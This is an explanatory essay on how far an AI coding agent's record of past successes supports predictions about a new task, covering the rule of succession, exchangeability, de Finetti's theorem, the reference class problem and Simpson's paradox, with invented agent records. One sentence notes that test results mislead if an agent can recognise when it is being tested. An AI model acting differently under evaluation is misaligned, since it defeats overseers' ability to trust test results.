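# Deciding Which Past Agent Successes Are Evidence About a New Task

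## What can a record of past successes say about the next task?

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called a scaffold, that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and turns its outputs into actions, such as editing a file or running a command. Software teams use agents to fix bugs, write tests and move databases from one layout to another. An agent's record lists the tasks it has attempted and whether it succeeded at each. People look at such records when they decide what an agent may do next. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over how far a run of past successes supports expecting another, and people who evaluate agents today use the formulas that came out of that argument.

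The decision is whether to let an agent do a task unsupervised. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that its coding agent would by default stop asking individual and team subscribers to approve each action, and that an automated check would block the dangerous ones. It still advised them to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so someone has to decide which tasks need review. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that unsupervised agents must meet a stricter standard, because nobody is there to catch their failures before they take effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

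### What goes into a record

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and the outcome as the state of the world when the agent stops. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, even if the agent announces that it has booked the flight. The article adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold (which it calls a harness) working together. Strictly, then, a model in a new scaffold is a different agent from the one that earned the record.

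A record of past successes can look very different depending on how success is defined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to analyze about 400,000 coding sessions. When the user showed at least intermediate expertise in the task, 91–92% of sessions achieved at least part of what the user wanted, but only 28–33% met the strictest standard, which required full success and hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. For novices the figures were 77% and 15%, so some of the agent's apparent success may be due to the person directing it.

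A single success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it on another attempt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that an agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in a single run, but repeated runs suggested that it would pass only about 6 of them more than 90% of the time. A single failure can also mislead. On another set of 15 tasks, the agent failed four in a single run but could solve two of those four in at least 10 of 15 attempts.

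In an invented record where none of this is in dispute, a coding agent has attempted 200 tasks and succeeded on 182. It succeeded on 147 of the 150 small bug fixes and 35 of the 50 database migrations, which change how a database is laid out without losing its contents. Some of the projects had automated tests, which check whether the software still behaves as it should. The agent succeeded on 31 of 42 migrations in projects with tests and 4 of 8 in projects without. Someone now wants to give it a migration in an unfamiliar project without tests.

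### From a tally to a probability

Suppose the agent has some fixed but unknown probability *p* of succeeding at each task. Before any results come in, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. A success makes high values more plausible: it multiplies the plausibility of each value by *p*. A failure multiplies it by 1 − *p*. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, the plausibility of each value is proportional to

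pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

When this curve is scaled so that the area under it is one, it is a Beta distribution, written Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). It starts flat, at Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two. One success gives Beta(2, 1) and a mean of 2/3, and a failure after that gives Beta(2, 2) and brings the mean back to 1/2.

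The probability that the next task succeeds is the average of *p* over this curve:

∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For whole numbers *a* and *b*, the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Putting that in above and below, nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace gave in the eighteenth century. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives it without calculus. A ball rolls along a table, and the place where it stops becomes a dividing line. Then *n* more balls roll, and each one that stops to the left of the line counts as a success. The *n* + 1 balls leave *n* + 2 gaps, counting the two ends, and the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. If *s* balls lie to the left of the line, so do *s* + 1 of the gaps, and the chance that the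 next ball is a success is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With two balls on the left and three on the right, that chance is 3/7.

The same formula holds for a software team that has a finite list of tasks and does each one once, even though the derivation seems to need an endless supply. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts how the philosopher C. D. Broad worked through the problem in 1918 for balls drawn from an urn and not put back. Broad got the same formula whatever the number of balls in the urn, as Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had in 1799.

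People who evaluate language models still use this approach. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which argues against the usual large-sample error bars when there are fewer than a few hundred results, starts its alternative calculation from Beta(1, 1). *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate tally for each of an agent's skills in each kind of situation. The system retires a skill once its failure count reaches four and its estimated probability of success drops below 0.45.

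### One record, several answers

The rule gives a different answer for each set of tasks we might count from the invented record. The last column shows the range that contains *p* with 95% probability.

| Tasks counted | Successes | Rule of succession | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 182 of 200 | 183/202, about 91% | 86–94% |
| Bug fixes | 147 of 150 | 148/152, about 97% | 94–99% |
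| Migrations | 35 of 50 | 36/52, about 69% | 56–81% |
| Migrations with tests | 31 of 42 | 32/44, about 73% | 59–85% |
| Migrations without tests | 4 of 8 | 5/10, or 50% | 21–79% |

The new task is a migration without tests, so it belongs to three of these rows. Its chance of success is 91%, 69% or 50%, depending on the row. Someone who would hand over the task at a 90% chance of success but not at 70% would hand it over based on the first figure and refuse based on the second, even though both come from the same list of results.

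The arithmetic in every row is correct. Zabell cites the statistician R. A. Fisher's remark that the rule follows from its assumptions, so anyone who objects to a particular use of it has to show that the case violates them. One assumption is the flat starting curve, which critics have long attacked, but it hardly matters in this example. Starting instead from Beta(5, 5), as if the agent had already succeeded on four tasks and failed on four, changes the three figures to 89%, 67% and 50%. By comparison, moving from the whole record to the migrations without tests lowers the estimate by 41 points under the flat curve.

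The other assumption is that the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability does not depend on their order. Laplace described what happens without a similar assumption. If we change the coin at every throw, he wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), "the past can shed no light upon the future". The rows differ in which past tasks count as throws of the same coin. A new task's comparison class is the set of past tasks someone counts as evidence about it, and this class must be chosen before the rule of succession can be applied.

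A narrow range also doesn't show that the class of past tasks was the right one. The range from the whole record is eight points wide, while the range from the eight migrations without tests is 58 points wide, because 200 results give a more precise estimate than eight do. But the 200 results estimate the agent's success rate on a mixture that is three-quarters bug fixes, and the two ranges don't overlap. A manager who prefers the first figure because it rests on more data is relying on a precise success rate for mostly other kinds of work.

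Laplace gave a similar warning with his best-known example. He assumed that history was five thousand years long, counted 1,826,213 sunrises, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again. Later writers mocked him for this. Zabell thinks they were unfair, because Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. The rule is based only on repetition, so an engineer who has read the new project's code should also use what they learned from it.

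Success rates in real records also vary by type of task. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, examined 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from five agents. Maintainers accepted 69.3% overall, but 84.0% of routine chores, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements. Devin, one of the agents, had a lower overall acceptance rate than OpenAI's Codex (61.6% against 77.9%) but a higher one on requests that dealt with tests (64.7% against 59.6%). Acceptance is an imperfect measure of success, since maintainers can merge faulty code and may judge documentation less strictly.

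Dividing by type of task is not enough either, because an agent's acceptance rate for nominally the same kind of work can vary with the type of project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks only at performance fixes. Maintainers of content and library projects accepted 84–87% of those from Codex, while maintainers of programming languages accepted 56%. This difference of about 30 percentage points is somewhat larger than the difference tests make to the migrations in the invented record.

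An agent's acceptance rate also depends on which pull requests are counted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests, apparently the full collection from which Pinna and colleagues drew their sample, and reports that 43% of GitHub Copilot's were accepted. Pinna and colleagues report 68%, after excluding pull requests that were still open, were made to projects without a permissive licence, or had no comments from anyone but their creator.

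### Three conclusions a record might support

A record of past successes most easily supports predictions about more tasks of the same mix. If the next 200 tasks arrive as the last 200 did, with three bug fixes to every migration, then about 91% of them should succeed, and we can predict this without knowing why migrations are harder. Even then, an agent that is likely to succeed at each task can be much less likely to succeed at all of them. Zabell gives the probability that all *N* tasks in a series succeed, once the first *n* have, as (n + 1)/(N + 1). An agent with 50 successes out of 50 therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at its next task but only about a 50% chance of getting through the next 50 without a failure.

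A team can also use a record kept by task type to estimate the success rate for a different mix of familiar tasks. If the team expects as many migrations as bug fixes next quarter, the overall 91% no longer applies, but the separate rates do. Weighting them equally gives (97% + 69%)/2, or about 83%. If three-quarters of the work is migrations, the figure falls to about 76%. The calculation assumes that next quarter's migrations resemble the last 50, of which 42 had tests. If most of the new ones have no tests, the team needs separate rates for migrations with and without tests, and the rate for those without would be based on only eight results.

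For any kind of task the agent has never tried, such as redesigning a payment system, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success, however easy or absurd the task is. With no attempts to learn from, the estimate comes entirely from the flat starting curve. Zabell recalls that John Maynard Keynes asked whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true. A better estimate needs some reason to think that success at the old tasks goes with success at the new kind, and the record can't be used to check this because it contains no attempts at the new kind.

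It is unclear which past results are evidence about the migration in the unfamiliar project. It is a migration without tests, and the agent's eight past results on such tasks give an estimate of 50%. But the record does not show which of those eight projects, if any, were new to the agent. Someone who thinks familiarity with a project makes little difference can use all eight results, while someone who thinks it makes a large difference may have none to use, even if they agree about every entry in the record.

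## When can past and new tasks be treated as interchangeable?

The two people with different interpretations of the eight migrations disagree about whether those tasks and the new one are exchangeable. One thinks the new project could be swapped with any of the eight without changing the expected result. The other doesn't, because only the new project is sure to be unfamiliar to the agent.

### Exchangeable and independent outcomes

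*An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) defines a finite sequence of random variables as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. For the outcomes of three tasks to be exchangeable, the sequence success, success, failure must be as probable as success, failure, success and as failure, success, success. Sequences with different numbers of successes may differ in probability. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first n terms are exchangeable for every n.

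Independence with an equal chance of success is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that if outcomes are independent, the probability of the next one is the same with the record as without it, so even 200 straight successes would not change the estimate.

Draws can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain 90% or 50% white balls, with the rest black, and someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back before drawing again. The first ball is white with probability 70%. The chance of white then black is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 17%. Black then white has the same chance, so the draws are exchangeable. The chance of two white balls is the average of 0.81 and 0.25, or 53%, so after one white ball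 the chance of a second is 0.53/0.70, or about 76%, rather than 70%.

The first ball raises the probability because it is evidence about the urn's composition. It has no physical effect on the second ball, and someone who already knew the composition would learn nothing from it. Fortini and Petrone add that the composition is fixed, not chosen at random, and is simply unknown to the person drawing. They conclude that exchangeability describes how a person uses information, not how the results come about.

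### De Finetti's theorem

In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every endless exchangeable sequence of successes and failures has the same probabilities as draws from an urn like this one. For any particular sequence of *n* results with *s* successes,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(p), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Here *p* is a possible long-run success rate. The factor pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of these results if the tasks were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*. The probability distribution μ gives the plausibility of each value of *p* before any results come in, and the integral averages this probability over μ. In the urn example, μ puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.5.

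The derivation of the rule of succession assumed that the agent has some fixed but unknown *p*. De Finetti's theorem makes this assumption unnecessary, because anyone who judges that order doesn't matter, and would still do so however long the record grew, is already reasoning as if such a *p* existed. Kirsch's proof also shows that μ is the distribution of the limit that the fraction of successes approaches as tasks accumulate. The average of pᵏ under μ is the probability that *k* tasks all succeed, and those averages for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on determine μ completely.

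Given a record, the probability that the next task succeeds is the probability of the record followed by a success, divided by the probability of the record. This is the same ratio that gave the rule of succession, with μ in place of the flat starting curve. If μ is Beta(a, b), the result is (s + a)/(n + a + b), which Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, calls a generalized rule of succession. Whatever μ is, the result depends on the record only through *s* and *n*, so these two numbers can replace a list of 200 results.

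How much one learns from a record depends on how spread out μ is. If μ has mean *m* and variance *v*, a first success raises the probability of another from *m* to *m* + *v*/*m*. In the urn example, *m* is 0.70 and *v* is 0.04, which again gives 76%. Someone who is certain that the agent succeeds at exactly 91% of tasks has a μ with no spread, so no record will change their estimate. *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability* (De Castro and Al-Najjar, 2009) therefore separates the belief that the tasks are similar enough to share a success rate from beliefs about what that rate might be. Exchangeability covers only the first belief, which also matters more for the invented record, since changing the starting curve moved the estimates by at most two points.

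### Short records

The theorem is exact only for infinite sequences. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, repeat an example by the statistician Persi Diaconis in which it fails for two draws. Suppose an agent has two migrations to run in a maintenance window with time for only one, and each is equally likely to get it. Exactly one will succeed, so a success on the first guarantees a failure on the second. The two outcomes are still exchangeable because their order carries no information. But no μ gives these probabilities, because *p* would have to be 0 to rule out two successes and 1 to rule out two failures.

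In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the integral's error. If *k* results are the beginning of a sequence of *n* exchangeable successes and failures, then for some μ the integral gives every event involving those *k* results a probability within 2k/n of the true one. The proof fixes the number of successes among all *n* tasks. The first *k* results are then like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of *n* balls, whereas the integral describes draws with replacement. When *n* is much larger than *k*, drawing with replacement rarely picks the same ball twice, so the two procedures nearly agree.

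In the invented record, the eight migrations without tests and the new one make *k* = 9. If they belong to a supply of 900 exchangeable migrations that the agent might have received, the bound is 2 percentage points. If only 50 such migrations could ever exist, the bound is 36 points, which guarantees very little. The theorem can therefore be used with a short record, as long as the supply of exchangeable tasks behind it is large. The bound applies to probabilities assigned before any results come in. Conditioning on one particular record means dividing by its small probability, which can magnify the error. A large supply also doesn't make the eight results more informative, so the range stays at 21–79%.

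### Interchangeable within a class

De Finetti thought full exchangeability was an extreme, describing it in 1938 as "a limiting case" of analogy between events (quoted in *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, 2021). The more general idea is partial exchangeability, in which results are interchangeable within a class but not across classes. Huttegger's examples are flips of two different coins and medical trials with men and women.

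Applied to the invented record, this means that any two bug fixes may change places and so may any two migrations, but a bug fix and a migration may not. The single success rate becomes two. If *s* of *m* bug fixes and *t* of *n* migrations succeed, the probability of the record is

∫∫ pˢ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ˢ qᵗ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵗ dμ(p, q)

where *p* is the success rate on bug fixes and *q* the success rate on migrations. The record now comes down to four numbers, 147 of 150 and 35 of 50.

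The joint distribution μ over the two rates determines how much a bug fix reveals about migrations. *Measuring Partial Exchangeability with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes the two extremes. If *p* and *q* are certain to be equal, all 200 tasks are exchangeable, and a bug fix is as informative about the next migration as a past migration is. If the two rates are independent, the bug fixes have no bearing on migrations, and a flat curve gives the 69% from the migrations alone. Between these extremes, the classes influence each other less as each accumulates its own results. Partial pooling is a way to calculate these intermediate cases.

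New information can split a class that looked uniform. Fortini and Petrone imagine a treatment tested in several hospitals. If every hospital gives the same treatment, a hospital's name carries no information and the hospitals are exchangeable. If the doses differ, the names matter, and hospitals with similar doses should have similar success rates. Similarly, someone who knows of no differences between the projects behind the 50 migrations can treat those projects as exchangeable, but that becomes hard to defend once they learn that 42 had tests and eight did not. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick later used exchangeability to decide which class a new case belongs to.

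### What breaks the assumption for agents

Costa (2025) writes in *From exchangeability to rational belief* that temporal order, causal dependence and context often break exchangeability outside idealized examples. All three can affect an agent's record.

A model update is the simplest case in which the order of results matters. The agent succeeded on four of eight migrations without tests, so the rule of succession gives a 50% chance of success on the next one, whatever order the results came in. But suppose the developer replaced the model after the first four. If those four failed and the next four succeeded, counting only the results since the update gives 5/6, or 83%. If the first four succeeded and the next four failed, it gives 1/6, or 17%. The overall tally is the same in both cases, so someone who sees only the tally can't tell which one happened.

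Memory causes a different problem because it lets one task change the result of the next. An agent that saves notes about a project may succeed at its fifth migration there because of what it wrote down during the first four. If much of its record comes from a few projects it knows well, the record overstates its chances in an unfamiliar one, where it has no notes. Fortini and Petrone describe a weaker symmetry, Markov exchangeability, that covers the simplest form of this dependence. It treats two sequences as equally probable if they start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of step, such as from a success to a failure. A team could then estimate separately how often the agent succeeds after a success and after a failure. Notes that accumulate over dozens of tasks would break this symmetry too.

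Tasks can also grow harder over time, since people tend to hand over easy work first and harder work as their trust grows. Early successes are then poor evidence about how the agent will do on later tasks. *Local Exchangeability* (Campbell, Syed and colleagues, 2019) treats exact exchangeability as usually too strong an idealization, and studies sequences in which swapping two observations made under similar conditions changes the probabilities only a little. A version of de Finetti's theorem still holds for these sequences, with a success rate that can drift. If a team's tasks are slowly getting harder, this is a reason to give recent results more weight than old ones.

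Even when all the past tasks are exchangeable with one another, the new one may not be exchangeable with them. If a program picks it at random from the same queue that supplied the first 200, nothing distinguishes it from them. But if an engineer asks about a migration because something in it looks strange, the fact that they asked is evidence that we don't have for the routine tasks in the record. A similar problem arises if the past results come from tests and the agent can recognise when someone is testing it.

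### Can data settle the matter?

Data can provide evidence against exchangeability among tasks the agent has already attempted. The invented record contains 18 failures in 200 tasks. If all 200 outcomes were exchangeable, every way of distributing those failures among the tasks would be equally likely, and the 50 migrations would have 4.5 failures on average. They had 15. The probability of 15 or more is below one in ten million, so the record is strong evidence against the 91% estimate for a migration.

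The same calculation is much less decisive about tests. If tests made no difference, we would expect 2.4 of the 15 failures to be among the eight migrations without tests. There were four, and the probability of four or more is about 18%. This is weak evidence that tests matter, but it doesn't justify merging the two groups, because with only eight results we could easily miss even a large difference.

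Both calculations use a finished record. A team that relies on an agent every day would rather detect a change as results arrive, and *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews a way to do this by betting against exchangeability. The method gives each result a score for how strange it is, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The newest result's p-value is the share of all results so far, including itself, that have a higher score, plus a random fraction of the share that have the same score. If the results are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were.

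An imaginary gambler bets that the p-values will not behave this way. Before each result, the gambler chooses a function *f* whose average between 0 and 1 is one. When the p-value *p* arrives, the gambler's capital is multiplied by *f*(*p*). *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a theorem by Jean Ville to such bets. If the results are exchangeable, the game is fair, and by Ville's theorem the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. A large gain is therefore evidence against exchangeability, and the team can check for it after every task.

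Suppose the 150 bug fixes in the invented record came first and the first three migrations then failed. A gambler who skipped the bug fixes starts betting at task 151 with *f*(*p*) = 1/(2√p), which pays well when *p* is small. The first failed migration is only the fourth failure in 151 tasks, so its p-value is at most 4/151 and the gambler's capital at least triples. The next two failures multiply the capital by at least 2.7 and 2.5, which leaves the gambler with at least 21 times the original stake.

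*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that gamblers of this kind lose capital when the data really are exchangeable. This gambler's timing was lucky, because one who had used the same *f* from the first bug fix would almost certainly have lost nearly all their capital by task 151. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains why the gambler needs p-values or some similar step. If the gambler uses the full sequence of raw results, the only games that are fair under every exchangeable distribution are those in which the capital never changes.

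Different tests suit different failures of exchangeability. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) describes Vovk's method as particularly powerful when the process changes at some point, as it would with a model update. The paper develops an alternative for sequences in which each result depends on the one before, which is closer to the effect of an agent's memory.

A system that learns from its own results is harder to monitor. Han and colleagues studied forecasting models that adjust themselves after deployment, monitoring them with a betting-based test on the same errors that guide the adjustments. In one simulation, each forecast shared 95 of its 96 target values with the next. This overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from two or three in 60 to 58 or 59, although nothing harmful had happened. Ten tickets about one faulty module might cause a similar false alarm in an agent's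 record. Adjustment can also hide a real change. When the data changed permanently, the adjusting model soon adapted and its errors shrank, while the errors of an unadjusted copy stayed high. The study did not involve agents, but an agent with memory also changes in response to its own work, so a team might learn something by running a second copy with its memory switched off.

No test of this kind can cover a type of task that has not yet appeared, because each p-value is computed from a task's result. Two people might agree about bug fixes and migrations, while one thinks that redesigning a payment system is like a migration and the other expects the agent to fail at it. As long as the record contains no payment systems, every bet has the same outcome whichever of them is right, and another thousand bug fixes would not change that. The same limit applies to the migration in the unfamiliar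 project if none of the eight projects without tests was new to the agent.

### A judgement about one's own uncertainty

Huttegger explains that de Finetti saw exchangeability as a personal judgement about the situation one is learning from, and thought that making it takes knowledge. He would not have expected a test to settle whether tasks are exchangeable. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in his early work, had instead treated exchangeability as a requirement of rationality for anyone who knows nothing about the order of events. De Castro and Al-Najjar express the judgement through bets, and allow that people may reasonably differ over which things are similar. A manager could ask whether they would be as willing to bet on the new migration as on one of the eight old ones if they had not yet seen its result. If they would rather bet on the old one, they don't regard the two as exchangeable.

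One objection is that a personal judgement can't justify any conclusion, because anyone may decline to make it. In *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, Schwarz gives the example of someone who has seen 100 ravens, all black. Probability theory allows that person to have started out believing that 100 black ravens would be followed by a white one. It also allows them to have given every possible sequence of colours the same probability, in which case the next raven is as likely to be white as black. Similarly, a manager who gave every possible sequence of successes and failures on 201 tasks the same probability would learn nothing about the last task from the first 200.

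Schwarz also shows that the judgement depends on how we describe the cases. In his example, a raven is "blight" if it is among the first 100 and black, or comes later and is white. After seeing 100 black ravens, someone whose beliefs are exchangeable with respect to blight will expect the next to be white. He calls the subjectivist answer "capitulation" because it leaves no grounds for calling this person irrational.

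The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose view Schwarz is attacking, replies that full exchangeability isn't necessary. Anyone whose beliefs have a similar symmetry, under some description, will expect past frequencies to continue under that description. Huttegger replies that the justification is always relative to a person's own judgments. People who judge the tasks exchangeable are committed to learning from them, and people who use the rule of succession while denying exchangeability are inconsistent. In a later post, Schwarz doubts that reasonable beliefs have any such symmetry. A reasonable person is unsure whether a sequence comes from a stable chance, a fixed pattern or a process in which each result depends on the last. They will therefore expect a strictly alternating sequence to keep alternating, which exchangeability rules out.

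The reply gives us grounds to criticize the manager, though it does not refute the person who expects a white raven. A manager who relies on the 91% while believing that migrations are harder than bug fixes is inconsistent, and we can show this without settling which beliefs everyone should start with. But a manager who relies on the eight migrations without tests is consistent if they think familiarity with a project makes no difference. To persuade them otherwise, a colleague would need to know something about how the agent works in a project it has never seen.

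## Which of the many classes a task belongs to should be used?

The migration in the unfamiliar project belongs to many more classes than we have counted so far. It is also a task in some programming language, for some customer, requested on some day of the week, and the agent may have a different success rate in each of those classes. John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century in *The Logic of Chance*, where he wrote that everything has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. The estimate depends on whether we use the figure for Englishmen of fifty or the figure for people with consumption. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class, another term for a comparison class.

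### How far to narrow

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Franklin 2010, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*). Narrowing the class removes past tasks that are unlike the new one. In the invented record, it removes first the 150 bug fixes and then the 42 migrations with tests. But it also leaves less data, which is why the 95% range for the last eight tasks was so wide. If we also require an unfamiliar project, there may be no tasks left. Cheng (2009) points out in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that if we narrow a class until it takes account of everything we know about a case, it contains only that case.

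The rule doesn't specify how much data is enough, but we can work out roughly when the narrower class gives a better estimate. If the true success rate on migrations without tests is about 50%, the rate observed in eight attempts will typically miss it by about 18 points through chance alone. Using all 50 migrations reduces the chance error to about 6 points but adds a second error, because migrations in general may be easier than those without tests. Independent errors add as squares, so the wider class gives the better estimate unless the true success rates of the two classes differ by more than √(18² − 6²), or about 17 points. The observed difference is 20 points, 70% against 50%, which narrowly favours the narrower class. But that difference is uncertain by about 16 points, so we can't tell from the record whether the narrower class is worth using.

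Franklin corrects the rule by adding that we shouldn't narrow a class by irrelevant attributes. If 10 of the 50 migrations began on a Tuesday and the day makes no difference, counting only those 10 would more than double the chance error and gain nothing. For Franklin, a feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, and the ideal class contains the cases that share all the relevant features. People can learn which features are relevant by measuring correlations or from what they already know, though he wants experts or cross-examination to test claims to such knowledge. He also warns that two features may matter together when neither matters alone. For example, an agent might succeed without tests in a project it knows, and succeed in a new project that has tests, but fail in a new project that has neither notes nor tests.

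The ideal class may also be empty. Franklin repeats a puzzle about Jones, a Texan philosopher. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and we know nothing about Texan philosophers, what is the chance that Jones is a millionaire? Franklin says this problem is unsolved. The same problem could easily arise with an agent's record. If an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks in unfamiliar projects, nearly all of them bug fixes, and at 50% of migrations without tests, its success rate on migrations without tests in unfamiliar projects could still be almost anything.

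*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives a similar puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. The attendees included ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only person who was both. The chance that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class. But nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make 11, and only 10 people paid, so someone must be in both groups. Only Alfred is, so he must have paid. We can work this out because the totals include Alfred. They would not help in this way with someone who arrived the next day, or with a new task, which is never included in the totals for past tasks.

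### A problem for every account of probability

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the choice of class affects every account of probability that gives useful guidance. Philosophers used to treat it as a difficulty for people like Reichenbach, who defined probability as a frequency. But someone who counts equally possible cases, as Laplace did, also has to choose how to divide up the possibilities. Someone who thinks of probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result has to decide which features belong to the set-up. If probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, it depends on which evidence we include and how we describe it.

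A subjectivist can avoid the problem by allowing any set of beliefs that obeys the laws of probability. Hájek replies that this leaves it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. The manager who could learn nothing from 200 results had beliefs that obeyed those laws. A subjectivist who adds that beliefs should match known frequencies has to choose which frequencies. De Finetti's approach also requires choosing a class, because judging that the new migration is exchangeable with the other 50 puts it in a class with them.

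Hájek thinks the question of what an event's probability really is disappears once we treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start with the probability of an event on its own and define the probability of A given B as P(A and B)/P(B). Hájek starts with the probability of A given B, so a probability always depends on some condition. The invented record then gives 91% for a task, 69% for a migration and 50% for a migration without tests, and these figures no longer contradict one another. Hájek concedes that his proposal doesn't tell someone which figure to rely on when they have to act.

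### When a comparison reverses

The choice of class can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose two invented agents have each attempted 100 tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Agent B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

Agent A succeeds more often than agent B on both easy and hard tasks, but less often overall. This is Simpson's paradox. An overall rate is an average weighted by how many tasks of each kind the agent attempted. For A it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, and for B it is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. B's overall rate is higher only because a larger share of its tasks were easy. People may have trusted A more and sent it the hard ones. If half of each agent's tasks had been easy, the same rates would give A 82.5% and B 75%.

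The more detailed table is sometimes the wrong one to use. Lindley and Novick (1979) showed this in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* by interpreting the same numbers in two ways. In the medical version, 50% of 40 treated patients recover, compared with 40% of 40 untreated patients. But the recovery rate is lower with the treatment for both men (60% against 70%) and women (20% against 30%). The treated group does better overall because most of its patients are men, who recover more often with or without the treatment. A doctor should therefore withhold the treatment from a new patient, even without knowing the patient's sex. If the patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the chance of recovery is 40% with the treatment and 50% without it.

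In the other version, the treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. The white variety yields better overall but worse among both tall and short plants. Here a farmer should plant the white variety. It tends to grow tall, and tall plants yield more, so the extra height is part of the benefit of planting it.

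Lindley and Novick conclude that no one way of analysing such a table is always correct, because the right one depends on how the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. The new patient is exchangeable with past patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. But considering the treatment doesn't make the new patient more likely to be a man, so the proportion of men among past treated patients is no guide to the new patient's sex. A new white plant is exchangeable with past white plants in both height and yield, so the farmer can use the overall rate for the variety. Lindley and Novick deliberately avoided saying that the variety causes the height, because they thought nobody had defined causation well enough. Later researchers gave a causal answer, using graphs that show what affects what.

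Both situations can arise with agents. If a task is easy or hard before anyone assigns it, a manager choosing between the two invented agents should prefer A. Suppose instead that the columns show whether the agent made a small or a large change to the code. B might have made more small changes because it finds simpler solutions. In that case, its 84% is the relevant figure for a new task, and comparing the agents separately on small and large changes would hide B's advantage.

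Even when difficulty is fixed in advance, the overall rates still predict next month's results if each agent keeps receiving the same mix of tasks, but they shouldn't be used to choose the agent for the next task. Assigning tasks by coin toss would have made the overall rates easier to compare. Lindley and Novick don't think randomizing is strictly necessary, since a person can also assign cases thoughtfully, but they see an advantage in a method that others will believe is unconnected to anything else that matters. Without random assignment, a colleague can always suspect that splitting the hard tasks further would reverse the comparison again.

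### The rate in a class and the chance of one task

Even when a class is the right one, an agent's success rate on it may differ from its chance of success on a particular task in the class. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. For an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

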